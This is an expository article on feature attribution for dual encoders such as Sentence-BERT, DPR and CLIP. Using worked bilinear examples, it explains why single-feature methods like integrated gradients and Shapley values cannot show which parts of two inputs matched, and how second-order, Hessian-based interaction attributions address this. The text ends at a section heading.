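# Why first-order attribution fails for models that multiply two embeddings, and the second-order methods used instead

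## Models that score two inputs by multiplying their embeddings

A dual encoder is a machine-learning model that compares two inputs, such as a question and a document, or a photograph and a caption. It turns each input separately into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and multiplies the two lists together to get a single score. Search systems, recommenders and image–text models use these scores to rank candidates. The score alone doesn't show which parts of the inputs produced it. Most techniques for explaining neural networks assign an importance number to each word or pixel, but several researchers who work on text similarity argue that such numbers are inadequate for dual encoders.

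In symbols, a dual encoder computes

f(a, b) = g(a)ᵀh(b) = Σₖ gₖ(a) hₖ(b)

where a and b are the two inputs, g and h are the encoders (usually neural networks), and gₖ(a) is the k-th number in the embedding of a. If g(a) = (2, 1) and h(b) = (3, −1), the score is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. The two inputs meet nowhere else: g never receives b, and h never receives a. A model whose two sides share one encoder, so that g = h, is a Siamese encoder.

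Many dual encoders use the cosine of the angle between the embeddings instead of the plain dot product:

f(a, b) = g(a)ᵀh(b) / (‖g(a)‖ ‖h(b)‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The cosine lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on the lengths of the embeddings. It equals the dot product of the embeddings after each is scaled to length one, so the first formula also covers the cosine version if each encoder ends with a normalisation step.

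### Three dual encoders in use

The best-known model for sentence similarity, Sentence-BERT (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019), is Siamese. It builds on BERT, a language model that produces one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). Reimers and Gurevych averaged those vectors into one embedding per sentence, fine-tuned the network on labelled sentence pairs, and compared sentences by cosine. Fine-tuning raised the rank correlation with human similarity ratings on a standard benchmark from 0.46 for plain BERT's averaged vectors to 0.77 for the base-sized Sentence-BERT model, which had no training on that benchmark.

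Document retrieval usually uses two different encoders because questions and passages are different kinds of text. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) trained one BERT network for questions and another for passages, and scored each pair by the dot product of their 768-dimensional embeddings. They searched about 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia. In one of their examples, a passage about "the villain Sauron" answers the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" Keyword search has trouble matching the two, but learned embeddings can place "bad guy" near "villain". For questions typed into Google, the top 20 passages contained the answer 78.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the keyword method BM25. BM25 did better on one of the five datasets, SQuAD. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect this is partly because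 SQuAD's annotators wrote the questions while looking at the passage and reused its words.

The third case is CLIP, which compares images with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and a linear projection maps the output of each into a shared space. CLIP then normalises the embeddings to length one and takes their dot product, which is the cosine of the angle between them. Training uses batches of 32,768 pairs and raises the cosine of each image with its own caption while lowering its cosine with the other captions in the batch. A learned temperature rescales all the scores by the same factor during training, so it doesn't change their ranking. To classify a photograph, a user embeds the names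 of the possible classes as text and picks the one with the highest score.

The form turns up well beyond these three. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning*, count ten families of methods that separate research communities developed largely in isolation. Among them are:

- factorization machines, common in recommenders, which give every feature (a user, a film) a vector and score a pair of features by the dot product of their vectors;
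- link prediction in knowledge graphs, where the method DistMult scores a possible relation between two entities by a dot product of their vectors, weighted component by component by a vector for the relation;
- value functions with goals in reinforcement learning, V(s, z) = φ(s)ᵀψ(z), which estimate how well an agent in state s will do at reaching goal z;
- attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer, which scores a query vector from one token against a key vector from another (the variant called linear attention uses φ(q)ᵀφ(k) directly as the weight).

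### The alternative: reading both inputs together

A cross-encoder joins the two inputs into one sequence and runs a single network over it, so its attention layers can compare any word of the first text with any word of the second. It never produces an embedding of either text alone. But to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, it has to process all 49,995,000 possible pairs, which Reimers and Gurevych estimate takes about 65 hours on one GPU. Sentence-BERT encodes each of the 10,000 sentences once, which takes about five seconds in total, and computing the cosines takes another hundredth of a second. Karpukhin and colleagues chose the dot product for the same reason, since a search system can embed its whole collection in advance only if the score splits into two separate encodings.

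Dual encoders are faster than cross-encoders but less accurate, sometimes only slightly. In Reimers and Gurevych's experiments, with the best training recipe for each, the large cross-encoder reached a correlation of 88.8 on the similarity benchmark and the large Sentence-BERT reached 86.1. The gap widened to about seven points when the models compared arguments on a controversial topic absent from training. Zhao and Li construct an extreme case, deciding whether two strings of eight bits are identical. There are only 256 possible strings, but a dual encoder needs embeddings of 231 numbers to get within 10% relative error, whereas a model that combines the inputs early solves the task exactly with 17 parameters. Late-interaction retrievers, which keep one embedding per token and match those, are a compromise between the two designs.

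### What feature attribution is for

Feature attribution divides the credit for one model output among the input features, such as the pixels of an image or the tokens of a text. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan. A doctor who can see which part of the scan led to the prediction can judge when to distrust it. Developers also use attributions to find bugs.

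Inspecting a dual encoder's embeddings directly tells a reader little, as Zhao and Li explain. Multiplying every g(a) by an invertible matrix A and every h(b) by the inverse transpose of A can change every number in every embedding, but it leaves all the scores the same. Under cosine scoring, applying any rotation to both sides also preserves the scores. A single component of an embedding therefore has no fixed meaning, so explanations usually go back to the words and pixels.

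People who want such explanations mostly want to know which parts of the two inputs matched. Someone auditing a search system might ask whether "bad guy" matched "villain" in the Sauron passage, or whether the film's title alone produced the match. *Similar, but why?* (Opitz, Michail and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software toolkit for such questions, cites searches in law and medicine, where it can be crucial to understand why a system returned some texts and left out others. It also cites the "right to explanation" in recent EU law. The question also arises in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model writes its answer from passages fetched by a retriever, and a match on the wrong words gives the model the wrong evidence.

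An explanation of an image–text model's score should show which part of the picture goes with which word. In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) need these matches from CLIP so they can compare them with where people look as they hear a sentence. In *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), who wanted to compare astronomical tables in historical documents, note that a similarity model is hard to check with labelled data alone, because a labeller would have to study many pairs and give each an exact similarity score.

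### First-order methods

A first-order attribution gives one number to each single feature. Write F(x) for the output to be explained and x₁, …, xₙ for the features. The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes slightly:

∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

Gradient × input multiplies this rate by the feature's value:

xᵢ · ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, the product is the feature's weight times its value, which is exactly what the feature adds to the output. Neural networks are not linear, and Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-variable network to show how both methods can fail. The network's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give the only feature no credit, even though the output is 1.

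Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a reference input r: an uninformative input that stands for the absence of the features. For images the usual choice is a black image; for text it may be a zero vector or a row of padding tokens, the filler symbols that bring texts to equal length. (Much of the literature calls this input a baseline, a word it also uses for rival methods in a comparison.) Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from r to x and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

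IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-variable example with r = 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the feature gets its full credit of ½ × 2 = 1.

That the credit comes out right is no accident. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, the property that the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference:

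Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(r)

If the output at the reference is close to zero, the attributions sum to approximately the output. A dual encoder has two inputs, so it needs two references, r_a and r_b.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are computed by switching the features one at a time from their reference value to their actual value and recording how much the output changes at each switch. The Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all possible orderings. Shapley values also satisfy completeness, but they can differ from integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues take F = min(x₁, x₂) with both references at 0 and the input at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, the feature that limits it, while Shapley values give each feature ½. Both methods satisfy completeness, so completeness alone does not determine how to share credit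 between features that act together, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Shapley values also take far more computation. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so a single ordering takes 10,000 runs of the network, while integrated gradients takes 20 to 300.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron splits the relevance it receives among the neurons that feed into it, roughly in proportion to their contributions, until all of it reaches the input features. LRP researchers call completeness "conservation". Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, because its result depends on how the network is built.

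### Derivatives of embeddings and of pairs

The methods for pairs of features rest on two further objects from calculus. An encoder has many outputs, one for each component of the embedding, so its first derivatives form a matrix, the Jacobian:

Jₖᵢ = ∂gₖ(a)/∂aᵢ

Row k holds the sensitivities of the k-th embedding component to every input feature. For text, the features aᵢ are the numbers in the vectors that represent the tokens inside the network, since one cannot differentiate with respect to a word. A sentence of 20 tokens with 768 numbers each has 15,360 features. To get one score per token, a method adds up the results for that token's 768 numbers.

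The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of a score:

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²F(x)/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

The Hessian's entry for features i and j measures how much the effect of feature i on F changes as feature j changes. The entry for x₁ and x₂ is 0 when F = x₁ + x₂, because neither feature alters the other's effect, and 1 when F = x₁x₂. When F is the score of a dual encoder, x concatenates the features of both inputs, so some entries of the Hessian concern two features of the same input and others concern one feature from each.

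A second-order attribution assigns a score to each pair of features. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) describes it as attribution applied twice. The first pass divides the prediction among the features, and the second divides each feature's share among the features it is paired with. For a dual encoder, the pair scores fit naturally into an attribution matrix, with the features of one input as rows and those of the other as columns. If the entry in the row "bad guy" and the column "villain" were large, the auditor would have an answer to the question about the Sauron passage.

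### The claim

The primer *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) states that first-order methods are not enough to explain a similarity score, because the two embeddings interact multiplicatively. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó had already written in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) that the predictions of these encoders "cannot be attributed to individual features", because the models compare two inputs instead of processing one. In August 2026, Shankar and colleagues made the same point about CLIP, calling integrated gradients "not applicable to dual encoders".

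These statements come from a small group of researchers. Möller co-wrote both the primer and the 2023 paper, and Padó co-wrote both the 2023 and the 2026 papers. Eberle and colleagues, a separate group in Berlin, made a milder point in 2020, that similarity scores decompose naturally on pairs of features. The wordings also differ in strength. "Not applicable" suggests that a first-order method cannot handle a dual encoder at all, whereas "do not suffice" allows that such a method might run and give correct numbers but omit what the user wanted to know.

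## Why scores for single features cannot show what was matched

A dual encoder with two linear encoders is simple enough to decide between these wordings. Let g(a) = Wa and h(b) = Vb, where W and V are matrices of fixed weights. The score becomes

s = (Wa)ᵀ(Vb) = aᵀMb = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ Mᵢⱼ bⱼ, where M = WᵀV

This model is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in a when b is fixed and linear in b when a is fixed. The weight Mᵢⱼ is the dot product of the i-th column of W and the j-th column of V, so it measures how closely the model aligns feature i of the first input with feature j of the second. Every term of the sum multiplies one feature from each input, so no term depends on a or b alone. Eberle and colleagues derive their point about pairs of features from the Siamese case, where W = V.

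Nobody needs a special method to find the attribution matrix of a bilinear model. Its entries are the terms themselves, and they add up to s exactly:

Aᵢⱼ = aᵢ Mᵢⱼ bⱼ

### Row sums and column sums

The gradient of s with respect to one feature of a is

∂s/∂aᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ bⱼ = (Mb)ᵢ

so gradient × input gives

aᵢ · (Mb)ᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢ Mᵢⱼ bⱼ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

The result is the sum of row i of the attribution matrix. By the same steps, gradient × input on bⱼ gives the sum of column j. The method therefore gives only the row and column sums, not the individual entries.

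Real encoders are not linear, but their gradients have a similar form. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂aᵢ = Σₖ (∂gₖ(a)/∂aᵢ) · hₖ(b)

The second input enters only through its finished embedding h(b), in which the encoder has already merged all the tokens or patches. Nothing in the formula refers to a particular feature bⱼ. For some networks the row-sum result even holds exactly. If doubling the input always doubles the output, as in a network of ReLU units (which compute max(0, x)) without bias terms, then each embedding component equals the sum of its own gradient × input scores:

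hₖ(b) = Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂hₖ(b)/∂bⱼ

Substituting this into the previous formula and multiplying by aᵢ again gives a sum over j of pair scores, which is a row sum.

### Opposite matches with identical scores

Suppose a caption a has two features, the words "dog" and "frisbee", and a picture b has two features, a dog region and a frisbee region. All four features equal 1, so a = b = (1, 1). In one model, M is the identity matrix and s = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, so "dog" matches the dog and "frisbee" matches the frisbee. In another, M is the swap matrix and s = a₁b₂ + a₂b₁, so "dog" matches the frisbee and "frisbee" matches the dog. Both are dual encoders, and the second differs only in that its image encoder swaps its two numbers.

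| Identity model | Dog region | Frisbee region | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "frisbee" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Column sum | 1 | 1 | 2 |

| Swap model | Dog region | Frisbee region | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "frisbee" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Column sum | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both models score 2 on this input, but their scores differ on others. If the caption contains only "dog" and the picture only a dog, the identity model scores 1 and the swap model scores 0, so anyone checking the model would want to know which one they had.

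Gradient × input gives both models the same scores. The gradient for each feature is its partner's value, which is 1 in either model, so all four features score 1. These scores total 4, twice the model's output, because each matched pair counts once in a row sum and once in a column sum.

Integrated gradients corrects the total when both inputs move together from a reference of zero. At a fraction α of the way along the path, every feature has the value α, so the gradient for each feature is also α. The average of α between 0 and 1 is ½, and each feature changes by 1, so each of the four features gets a score of ½. The scores add up to 2, as completeness requires, but they are again the same in both models.

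Each feature's Shapley value is also ½ in both models. Switching on the features in the order a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂ changes the identity model's score by 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the swap model's by 0, 0, 1 and 1. A single ordering can therefore distinguish the models, but the Shapley value averages over all 24 orderings. Within a matched pair, whichever feature comes second gets the whole increase of 1, and each comes second in half of the orderings.

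Any other first-order method that ignores the features' names would also give the identity and swap models the same scores. In the identity model, exchanging a₁ with b₁, or the first pair with the second, leaves the formula unchanged, so all four features have the same role and must get the same score. Swapping the names b₁ and b₂ turns the identity model into the swap model without changing the input, so the swap model's four features must get that score too.

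### How first-order methods share out an interaction

Several theoretical papers explain where the halves and the ones come from. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, rewrote fourteen methods as different rules for sharing out two kinds of effect. An independent effect belongs to one feature and corresponds to a main effect. An interaction effect appears only when every member of a group of features is present. Their example is a network that recognises a study room:

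f = 3 · book + 2 · desk · lamp · book

With all three objects present, the output is 5. Shapley values give the book its own 3 and split the interaction of 2 equally among the three objects, so the book gets 3⅔ and the desk and lamp get ⅔ each. Occlusion-1 removes one feature at a time and records how far the output falls, so it gives each object the full interaction. The book gets 5 and the desk and lamp get 2 each, for a total of 9. For the caption and the picture, Occlusion-1 would give all four features a score of 1, as gradient × input does.

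When the reference is zero, gradient × input gives each factor in a product aᵢbⱼ the whole product, because the gradient at the input contains the other factor's value. Deng and colleagues instead classify gradient × input as a method that assigns each feature only its independent effect, which fits an expansion of the function around the input itself.

They also propose three principles for a fair division. A feature should receive all of its own independent effect, an interaction should be divided only among the features that take part in it, and the shares should add up to the whole interaction. Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy all three, but their scores still don't show which features interacted. A lamp's score of ⅔ could come from its interaction with the desk and the book, or from its independent effect alone.

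The information these methods leave out is uniquely defined. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that, under modest conditions, a function splits in only one way into a constant, main effects and pure interactions. A pure interaction, or synergy, is zero whenever any feature in it is at its reference value. The identity model splits into the synergies a₁b₁ and a₂b₂, and the swap model into a₁b₂ and a₂b₁. First-order methods differ in how they distribute each synergy among its features. Shapley values split it equally, while integrated gradients splits a product of powers in proportion to the exponents.

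Shapley values and integrated gradients can divide the same product very differently. For F = x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂, with both features equal to 2 and a reference of zero, Shapley values give each feature half the output, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call "unsophisticated". Integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101. In the bilinear model every exponent is 1, so both methods give each feature in a product half. With non-linear encoders the shares can differ, but neither method's share shows which other features were in the product.

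Shapley values also ignore the sizes of the factors. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) considers a product of d independent features that each average zero over the data, with any absent feature replaced by its average. Every feature gets exactly 1/d of the output, whatever its value. Under those conditions, two matched features with values 100 and 0.01 would each get half of their product.

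A reader of Shapley values may not even learn that an interaction took place. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, compare two functions at the input (1, 1, 1):

f₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

f₂ = x₁ + 2x₂x₃

f₁ and f₂ both output 3, and all three features get a Shapley value of 1 in each. But increasing x₁ has the same effect on f₁ as increasing x₂, while f₂ changes more when x₂ increases than when x₁ does.

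Their explanation is geometric. Shapley values come from projecting the model onto additive models, in which each feature adds a fixed amount regardless of which others are present. The residual is the part that doesn't fit, and it is zero for every feature exactly when the features do not interact. In a bilinear model with a zero reference, a feature contributes only when its match is also present, so every feature with a match leaves a non-zero residual. Sets of features also have residuals, and a set's residual is zero when its members interact only with one another. The pair {a₁, b₁} has a zero residual in the identity model and a non-zero one in the swap model. A quantity defined on pairs can therefore distinguish these two models, which no score for single features can do.

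### Gradients that vanish or cancel

In dual encoders, gradients can also vanish at the reference. In the bilinear model, the gradient with respect to a is Mb and the gradient with respect to b is Mᵀa, so both are zero when both references are zero. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its value and slopes at one point, would therefore give a score of zero for every pair of inputs if taken at the zero reference. Eberle and colleagues similarly find that when they expand a similarity score very close to zero, the constant and first-order terms vanish and the second-order terms, which use the curvatures, account for the whole score. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by collecting gradients along the path, where they are no longer zero. With non-linear encoders, the gradient with respect to a vanishes at the reference if h(r_b) is zero. Real encoders seldom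 map a black image or a row of padding tokens to exactly zero, so some main effects usually survive.

Cosine scoring has a different problem. Write u and v for the two embeddings and û and v̂ for the same vectors scaled to length one. The gradient of the cosine with respect to u is

∇ᵤ cos(u, v) = (v̂ − cos(u, v) · û) / ‖u‖

Subtracting cos(u, v) · û removes the part of v̂ that points along u, leaving a vector at a right angle to u. Making u longer does not change its angle to v, so the cosine has no slope in that direction. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) states this result, credits it to earlier work, and gives the gradient's length as sin φ / ‖u‖, where φ is the angle between the embeddings. The paper studies training, where the right angle means that every gradient step lengthens the embedding. *When Does Embedding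 Magnitude Matter?* (2026), also about training, contrasts the cosine with the plain dot product, whose gradient can change both the direction and the length of an embedding.

Gradient × embedding scores therefore always sum to zero, whatever the cosine similarity. Take u = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The gradient with respect to u is (0.128, −0.096). Multiplying it componentwise by u gives 0.384 and −0.384, which cancel. The individual scores may still be good enough to rank the components.

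In the extreme case of a perfect match, the embeddings point the same way, so sin φ and the gradient are both zero. Each token's gradient is computed from the embedding's gradient, so comparing a sentence with itself gives a cosine of 1 but a gradient × input score of 0 for every token. Integrated gradients avoids this as long as the embedding changes direction along the path from the reference, because its scores then add up to the change in the cosine.

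Integrated gradients has a blind spot of its own. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, use a network that computes XOR: its output is high when exactly one of two features is on, and low when both are on or both are off. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients gives the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) identical attributions. The formula shows why:

XOR = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

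At (0, 0) neither feature differs from the reference, so both get 0. At (1, 1) each feature gets 1 for its main effect and −1 for its half of the interaction, which cancel to give 0 again. The second-order method that Janizek and colleagues propose distinguishes the two inputs, because it gives a negative interaction at (1, 1).

A small dual encoder can compute XOR. With embeddings g(x₁) = (x₁, 1 − x₁) and h(x₂) = (1 − x₂, x₂), the dot product is x₁(1 − x₂) + (1 − x₁)x₂, which equals the formula above. The cancellation can therefore happen in a dual encoder.

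In their paper on residuals, Kumar and colleagues use the same formula to show how such a cancellation could hide discrimination. An imaginary college scores its applicants by f = g + d − 2gd, where g is gender and d is department, each coded as 1 or −1. It admits only applicants with positive scores. An applicant with g = d = 1 scores 0 and is rejected. Both Shapley values are also 0 if g and d each average zero over the applicants. But the same applicant with g = −1 would have scored 2 and been admitted. An auditor who used only Shapley values would see no sign of the discrimination.

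### First-order maps with one input held fixed

First-order methods can still be useful on dual encoders. Once b is fixed, f(a, b) is a function of a alone. An image classifier typically computes the score for a class as the dot product of an image embedding and a stored weight vector, and h(b) takes the place of that vector. When CLIP classifies photographs, for example, the embedding of a class name serves as the weights.

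In the two-word example, suppose the picture stays fixed at (1, 1) and integrated gradients moves only the caption, starting from zero. The gradient for each word is 1 along the whole path, so each word gets an attribution of 1, and the total is 2, the model's full score. The row sums therefore correctly show how much each word adds to the score for this picture. Gradient × input gave a total of 4 only because that total combined separate explanations for the caption and the picture.

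Shankar and colleagues' phrase "not applicable" is therefore too strong. The primer is right that first-order methods do not suffice for a user who wants to know what matched what. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the 2023 paper on Siamese encoders, is similarly measured. It says that common first-order methods give only "limited insights" into dual encoders.

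Grad-ECLIP is a good example of what a map with one input fixed can do. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, designed it to show which regions of an image matter for CLIP's match with a given text. It works on an attention layer of the image encoder, normally the last. There a special class token, whose vector becomes the image embedding, collects a weighted sum of value vectors, one for each patch of the image. Grad-ECLIP scores patch i in three steps:

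1. It differentiates the image–text score with respect to the collected vector, which gives a weight w_c for each component c.
2. It compares the class token's query with the patch's key and rescales the results across the image to run from 0 to 1, which gives a weight λᵢ for the patch. The usual attention weights are too sparse for this, because they pick out only a few patches.
3. It combines both weights with the patch's value vector vᵢ and discards negative results: Hᵢ = max(0, Σ_c w_c λᵢ vᵢ_c).

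The text affects the map only as a single embedding, through the weights w_c. Applying the same procedure to the text encoder, with the image fixed, gives each word a score.

The maps do change with the text. In one photograph of a person in the snow, the prompt "holding" highlights the area around the hands, while "standing" highlights the legs and some sticks in the background. The map for "banana" is strongest on the yellow colour in a photograph of a banana, but follows the curve in a pencil sketch.

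Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted pixels affect CLIP's output. They deleted pixels in order of importance, 0.5% of the image at a time for 100 steps, and measured how fast CLIP's classification accuracy fell. They then inserted pixels in the same order and measured how fast it rose. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, Grad-ECLIP had the largest gap between insertion and deletion results of the methods compared, though CLIPSurgery did about as well on insertion alone. The comparison left out Shapley and masking methods, partly because they require so much computation.

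These results are good evidence that the maps highlight the parts of an image that raise its score for a text. But a model that swapped which words match which regions could pass the same test, so the results are not evidence about those matches.

Two such maps, one for the image and one for the caption, are easy to misread together because they do not show which word the model matched to which region. For a photograph with the caption "A dog is playing with frisbee", Grad-ECLIP highlights "dog" and "frisbee" in the caption, and Zhao and colleagues point out that these words correspond to the regions highlighted in the image. But the viewer infers that correspondence from knowing what dogs and frisbees look like. A model that matched "dog" to the frisbee and "frisbee" to the dog could produce the same two maps.

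The danger is greater when the viewer has no such knowledge. In a chest X-ray example, Zhao and colleagues report that a fine-tuned CLIP locates the anomaly and matches it with the words "defined opacities largely". The maps are evidence that the anomaly and those words each raised the score, but they can't show that the two did so together.

### What the two maps leave undetermined

Multiplying the two maps, so that an important word and an important region count as a pair, does not generally recover the matches. In the two-word example, multiplying each row sum by each column sum and dividing by the score gives 1 × 1 / 2 = ½ in all four cells, which is wrong for both models. This estimate would be exact if the embeddings had only one component, because the attribution matrix would then be a single column of numbers times a row of numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds of components, each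 of which adds its own product to the matrix, and the row and column sums do not determine the separate products.

The number of unknowns grows quickly with the size of the inputs. A caption of 10 tokens and an image of 196 patches have an attribution matrix of 1,960 entries. The two maps contain 206 numbers, one of which is redundant because both maps have the same total. That leaves 1,755 entries free to vary without changing either map. Moeller and colleagues obtain maps of the image or the caption by summing their pair scores over a chosen span of words or region of the image, but the pair scores can't be recovered from these sums.

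Summing can also hide a feature that matters. Suppose the word "dog" contributes +3 through a dog in the picture and −3 through a cat beside it. Its row sum is 0, the same as for a word whose contributions are all 0. This is plausible because Moeller and colleagues find that CLIP models penalise mismatches between captions and images as well as rewarding matches.

A one-word query avoids this difficulty because the attribution matrix has only one row, which a map of the other input shows in full. The maps for "holding" and "standing" are of this kind. In the bilinear model, running one prompt per word would also rebuild the matrix for a whole sentence, because the sentence's score is the sum of its words' scores. In a real text encoder, however, the words of a sentence affect one another. "Dog" on its own has a different vector from "dog" in "hot dog", so the separate maps need not add up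 to the map for the full caption. Comparing the full caption's image map with the map after deleting one word would take context into account, but the difference between those maps is already a second-order attribution, because it measures how the effect of each patch depends on that word.

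## Second derivatives and the interaction part of a score

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the other, and a subtraction can measure how strongly. Input a adds f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) to the score when b is present. When the reference r_b takes the place of b, input a adds f(a, r_b) − f(r_a, r_b). The gap between these amounts is the mixed difference:

f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)

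If a adds the same amount either way, the mixed difference is zero. A constant in the score, or a term that depends on only one input, appears as often with a plus sign as with a minus sign and cancels. For a dual encoder, the dot product of the two changes in embedding remains:

(g(a) − g(r_a))ᵀ(h(b) − h(r_b))

The rest of the score consists of a constant, f(r_a, r_b), and a main effect for each input. The main effect of a is f(a, r_b) − f(r_a, r_b), the amount a adds on its own, and the main effect of b is f(r_a, b) − f(r_a, r_b). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list the same four parts for a two-player game, and here each whole input counts as one player.

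Even a dual encoder whose embeddings are single numbers can have all four parts. Let g(x) = x + 1 and h(y) = y + 1, and take a = b = 1 with both references at 0. The score is 2 × 2 = 4.

| Part of the score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | f(0, 0) | 1 |
| Main effect of a | f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 2 − 1 | 1 |
| Main effect of b | f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 2 − 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 | 1 |

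Multiplying out (a + 1)(b + 1) = 1 + a + b + ab gives the same parts. Interaction makes up only a quarter of the score, even though all the model does is multiply two embeddings.

### References with non-zero embeddings

Moeller and colleagues write that the predictions of dual encoders depend only on feature interactions, because every term of the dot product multiplies a number from one embedding by a number from the other. But those numbers are embedding components, not input features, and a component can have a part that stays the same whatever the input is. Write Δg for g(a) − g(r_a) and Δh for h(b) − h(r_b). Every dual encoder's score then splits as follows:

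f(a, b) = g(r_a)ᵀh(r_b) + Δgᵀh(r_b) + g(r_a)ᵀΔh + ΔgᵀΔh

The constant and both main effects each contain the embedding of at least one reference. Unless the vectors happen to be at right angles, all three terms are zero only if both references have zero embeddings, in which case the whole score is interaction.

The size of the interaction therefore depends on both the reference and the model. In the example, moving both references to −1 makes their embeddings zero, and the interaction becomes 2 × 2 = 4, the entire score. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the reference among the choices that define an attribution and conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn warn that some models may have no input that represents the absence of features, and that methods of this kind may be poorly suited to those models.

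An ordinary encoder may have no input whose embedding is zero. Möller and colleagues needed a reference that scores zero against every other input, which they found "not trivial to find". They instead chose a row of padding tokens and subtracted its embedding from every embedding the model produces, so that the padding's own embedding becomes zero. But the dot product of two shifted embeddings is the mixed difference of the original model, so the shift removes the main effects from the score instead of explaining them. This changes the score, and they had to fine-tune their models to work with it.

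Moeller and colleagues leave CLIP unchanged and assume that f(r_a, b), f(a, r_b) and f(r_a, r_b) are all close to zero. They acknowledge that their pair scores therefore add up only approximately to the model's score. Computing those three scores for a given pair shows whether the assumption holds.

Under cosine scoring, no reference can have a zero embedding, because every embedding has length one. The problem is worst for a Siamese encoder with the same reference on both sides, since f(r, r) is then 1. Suppose such a model compares a sentence with itself, and the sentence's embedding is orthogonal to the reference's. The score is 1, but the mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Adding the constant, which is 1, and the two main effects, which are −1 each, brings the total back to 1. Pair scores that add up to the mixed difference would therefore sum to twice the actual similarity.

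### The blocks of the Hessian

The mixed difference compares an input with a reference that may be far away. One can also compute it for tiny changes in a single feature aᵢ and a single feature bⱼ. The mixed difference divided by the product of the two changes approaches the second derivative ∂²f/∂aᵢ∂bⱼ, an entry of the Hessian, as the changes shrink to zero.

The Hessian of a dual encoder has four blocks, depending on which input each feature comes from:

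| | Features of a | Features of b |
|---|---|---|
| Features of a | Σₖ hₖ(b) · ∂²gₖ/∂aᵢ∂aᵢ′ | Σₖ ∂gₖ/∂aᵢ · ∂hₖ/∂bⱼ |
| Features of b | the cross-input block, transposed | Σₖ gₖ(a) · ∂²hₖ/∂bⱼ∂bⱼ′ |

The diagonal blocks of the Hessian describe interactions between features of the same input, such as "hot" and "dog" in a caption. The cross-input block is the product of the two encoders' Jacobians, J_g(a)ᵀJ_h(b), so computing it takes only first derivatives.

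Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SmoothHess* that ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their Hessian is zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues note that methods based on the plain Hessian therefore detect no interactions in them. This is true of a ReLU network with a single output, including a cross-encoder that reads both texts together. In a dual encoder with ReLU encoders and dot-product scoring, only the within-input blocks of the Hessian are zero almost everywhere. For example, if g(a) = max(0, a) and h(b) = max(0, b), the score for positive inputs is ab, and its cross-input second derivative is 1.

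The cross-input block still describes the score only near the input. Let g be Sundararajan and colleagues' one-variable network, which levels off at 1, and let h(b) = b. At a = 2 and b = 1, with references at 0, the score and the mixed difference are both 1, but the cross-input entry is 0 because g is flat at a = 2. Janizek and colleagues make the same objection with an XOR network. Its output is flat around every input in the data, so its Hessian is zero at those inputs even though the two features interact.

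### Hessian × Product

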